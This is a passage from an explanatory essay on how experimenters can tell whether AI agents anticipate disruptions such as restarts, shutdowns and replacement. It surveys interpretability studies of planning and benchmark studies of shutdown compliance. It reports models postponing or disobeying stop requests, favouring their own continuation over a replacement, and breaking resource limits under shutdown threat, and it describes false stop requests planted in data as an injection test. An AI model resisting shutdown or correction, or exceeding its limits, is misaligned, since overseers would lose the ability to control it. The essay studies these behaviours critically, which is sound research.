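Giving the warning without the restart rules out a reaction to the restart itself. An agent that only reacts would not save in this run, because it changes its behaviour only after losing work. If the agent still saves, the warning or something else that came earlier must have caused it to. Experimenters use the same method in eyeblink conditioning when they play the tone without the air puff.

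Restarting the server without a warning tests whether the agent's saving depends on the warning. If the agent saves just as often, it is either saving out of habit or responding to another cue, such as the server slowing down before it restarts. The experimenter then has to remove that cue and repeat the test. If the agent loses its work and rebuilds it, it can still correct by feedback, and its earlier saving depended on the warning.

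Changing the delay between the warning and the restart tests whether the agent uses the announced time. An agent that saves its work 25 minutes into a 30-minute warning and 55 minutes into a 60-minute one is probably timing its response to the restart. But if it saves immediately in both cases, it may still have predicted the restart correctly, because saving early can be a sensible precaution. The test is more informative when saving too early has a drawback, such as having to save again later.

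Making the warning uninformative is harder with a language model than with an animal. An animal can learn over many trials that a tone no longer predicts a puff, but a model with fixed parameters starts every run with the same expectations, so the evidence has to be in its record. The experimenter could include a log in which restarts follow the notice no more often than they occur without it, or have the notice name a different server. Either way, the experimenter should compare these runs with runs that have no notice, because an agent may save occasionally anyway. An uninformative notice should leave the rate of saving about the same, so an agent that saves more often after one is responding to the notice despite its lack of information.

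Comparing against agents that get no warning is also necessary to measure the size of the effect. If 90% of agents save after a real warning and 70% save without one, the warning accounts for only 20 percentage points, so the 90% figure alone would overstate the evidence for anticipation.

Reaction and anticipation are in one way easier to tell apart in language models, because an experimenter can copy the same record hundreds of times, add a notice to half of the copies and run them all from the same point. No run carries over memory from another, so practice can't explain a difference between the two groups.

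Even an agent that passed all these tests might be following a detailed rule about notices, servers and times. Testing whether a prediction inside the agent causes the behaviour requires changing only that prediction, as in the earlier test on the reservoir computer's forecast. In a neural network, this requires first finding the prediction in the network's internal numbers.

### Look-ahead in a puzzle-solving agent

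In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The board had 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the board.

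They first looked for information about the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity in 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted both directions far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

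The network also changed its routes as it worked. It extended them forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer, clear one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait.

The decisive test used levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity to represent the long route instead, and counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by that route. The table compares these interventions with ones of similar strength in random directions.

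| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions did better than the random controls in every layer, though the controls varied so much that the exact gaps are uncertain. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't establish whether an agent uses its world model, but these interventions are good evidence that this agent's internal plan affects what it does.

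In Sokoban, however, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the whole board is visible, so the agent only has to predict the results of its own actions. Predicting when a server will restart or a person will step in also requires information about causes outside the agent.

### Planning the next words

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When writing a rhyming couplet, a model could improvise until it needs a rhyme, or it could choose the last word first and write the line to fit. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the last word first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes their example, in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the model's second line ended with "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit",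 the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this kind of result to define planning strictly. A model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Reading a future word from the network isn't enough to show planning, because if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its later outputs even if the model planned nothing.

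Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The expected word is "accountant", which needs "an" before it. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

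This is planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning over a whole line of verse. When they altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the models didn't choose the preceding words to lead up to it, since they were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from the altered one.

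Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses. They trained probes on models from three families to predict, at the line break, the rhyming word the model would write about eight tokens later. The probes worked well, and better in larger models. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

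They then replaced the internal activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The change had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes could detect the rhyme there. Those models kept using the last word of the first line ("fright"), which is still available when they need a rhyme, so they don't have to choose "night" in advance.

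*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It also requires evidence that a planned rhyme affects the words before it. The disagreement may depend partly on where and how the studies intervened, since Ma and Rui's negative results concern the line break in particular. So far there is good causal evidence that some models plan words ahead, but not that all large models do so in the same way.

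The model writes the planned rhyme itself, so its representation of "rabbit" is closer to a decision than to a prediction about the world. To show that a model internally predicts a shutdown, researchers would have to find its representation of it, change that representation, and observe a change in what the agent does before the shutdown.

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers an easier place to look for a forecast. But as Sainburg and Weinreb point out, such reasoning can be a plausible after-the-fact explanation rather than the cause of the action. An experimenter could test this by editing the forecast in the written reasoning, for example from "the server restarts soon" to "the server stays up", and letting the model continue. If the agent saves its work either way, the written forecast probably wasn't the reason it did so.

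### Stop requests in the middle of a task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how seven models respond to being told to stop. They cut off records of unfinished tasks at ten points and added a request to shut down. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. Using 50 tasks from each source and six wordings of the request, they ran 63,000 tests.

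The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for the request's digital signature to be checked. A reply that simply carried on with the task counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

In a smaller set of tests, the request came as plain text with no way to check its source. Biyani and colleagues also hid a false stop request inside files and other data that the model read during a task. A model should ignore such a request, since anyone could have put it there. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

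| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped at a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

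Fable 5 ignored almost all the false requests, but without a signature check it also failed to comply with 23% of the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all the real requests but also stopped for most of the false ones. A model can therefore have a low rate of non-compliance because it stops for anybody. With the check, Fable 5 complied every time on this benchmark, which suggests that doubt about the sender explains much of its earlier non-compliance. But the check came with explicit options for stopping and a reminder, which may also have helped.

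Doubt about the sender can't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair.

The wording made a large difference. On SWE-chat, models failed to comply with 2.7% of direct requests to stop, but with only 0.3% of messages that the task had been cancelled. Cancellation messages had the lowest failure rate on all three sets of tasks. This resembles the box-sorting robot that follows current orders, which has no error to correct once the order drops to zero. If the models were protecting their own operation, cancelling the task should make less difference, because the run ends either way. Without a signature check, however, models complied most reliably with an emergency halt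 from a human overseer.

Without the signature check, non-compliance was highest when agents were warned that they had used 95% of their token budget and then ordered to stop. The rates were 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.9% and 3.1% for the overseer's halt. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning by trying to finish its repair before the budget ran out. The message works as preview here, because the model learns from it that it will soon be unable to act. But the message also orders the model to stop immediately, so hurrying to finish means disobeying it.

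An agent protecting nearly finished work might resist more towards the end of a task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the earliest part of the record to 1.2% in the latest. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen 3.8 27B's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it described fewer requests as suspicious. The amount of work at stake may therefore explain some of the SWE-bench results, but not the Terminal-Bench pattern.

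All these responses come after the request, so they are reactions to it. The test doesn't measure whether a model would have acted earlier if it had expected the request. On the two benchmarks, the software also didn't carry out the models' commands, and the record could have come from a different model's work. This kept the conditions equal, but a model's reply had no consequences for it to respond to.

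### Announced replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a different announcement. They told a model that it was an AI system in use and that a new system might replace it, gave it test scores for both, and asked whether to make the change. Then they asked the same model the same question with the same scores, but told it that it was the new system.

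Suppose the current system averages 80% and the new one 81.5%. A model could reasonably decide for or against switching for such a small improvement, but it should make the same choice in both roles. Migliarini and colleagues defined the self-preservation rate as how often a model chose to keep the current system when in the role of that system, but chose the new one when in the role of the new one.

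Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Tossing a coin would give a rate of 25%, so a rate of 20% or 30% isn't by itself a sign of bias. But coin tosses would produce the opposite pattern just as often, with a model arguing against itself in both roles, and this was extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better.

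The test can't establish the motive that the measure's name suggests. A lawyer who argued for whichever client they were given would score 100% without any personal interest in the result. A model playing the new system tends to favour itself even though that system isn't yet in use and has no operation to preserve. Loyalty to an assigned role could explain why models favour themselves in both roles.

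More reasoning reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 85.6% to 41.6% with reasoning switched on. If the bias came from a careful calculation of how to remain in operation, more reasoning would probably strengthen it. The fall fits better with a quick response to the role that the model partly corrects when it compares the scores. Calling the successor a continuation of the same system also reduced the bias, while presenting it as a competitor increased the bias.

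### Other explanations for the results

In both of these experiments, the researchers supplied the forecast, so the model didn't have to predict its replacement from other evidence. The tests measure what a model does with a given prediction, which is only part of anticipation. An agent at work might have to infer the same event from a budget report or a change in someone's messages.

Comparing runs with and without an announced disturbance helps show whether an agent anticipates it, but the announcement can change more than the agent's forecast. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that some models tended to disregard a limit on resources when told that they would be shut down if they failed their task. That statement also made success more important. A better control would replace shutdown with another consequence of failure, such as a financial loss for the user. If models broke the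 limit equally often under both statements, the shutdown itself wouldn't be the reason.

Conflicting instructions cause a similar problem, because an agent that continues a task after a user tells it to stop may be giving priority to the earlier instruction to finish. Rajamanoharan and Nanda made this criticism of an earlier report of shutdown resistance, according to Migliarini and colleagues. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, agents said the task took priority in 12% of non-compliant cases on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. Another model assigned these labels, and the researchers don't treat them as proof of motive. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

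Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In a survival simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. These percentages match five trials in six and one in six. With so few trials, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the wording had no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both wordings, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Even if the wording did affect GPT-4o, the reason is unclear, because the word "game" might have suggested a test or might have changed how a player ought to behave.

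Biyani and colleagues reduced this problem by using real conversations, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests than the benchmark tasks. Non-compliance on these conversations was higher than on SWE-bench but lower than on Terminal-Bench, so the results don't clearly show that models resisted more when a test was harder to spot. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and a judge's ability to recognise a test isn't the same as the tested model's.

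*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This means that there is some supporting evidence but the studies have serious limitations, not that the behaviour is improbable. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and it may over-represent striking positive results because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence.

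Biyani and colleagues' method could be adapted to test anticipation more directly. An experimenter could take a recorded task and insert, well before the end, a notice that an operator will stop the agent in 20 steps. Other copies would have no notice, a notice about a different agent, or a notice of a stop in 40 steps. The agent would then work with real tools, and in half of each group the stop would never come. The experimenter would measure what the agent did before the stop was due. Saving its work and leaving a summary for the operator would both be anticipation, and so would trying to prevent the stop, but the experimenter would have to count attempts to prevent it separately.
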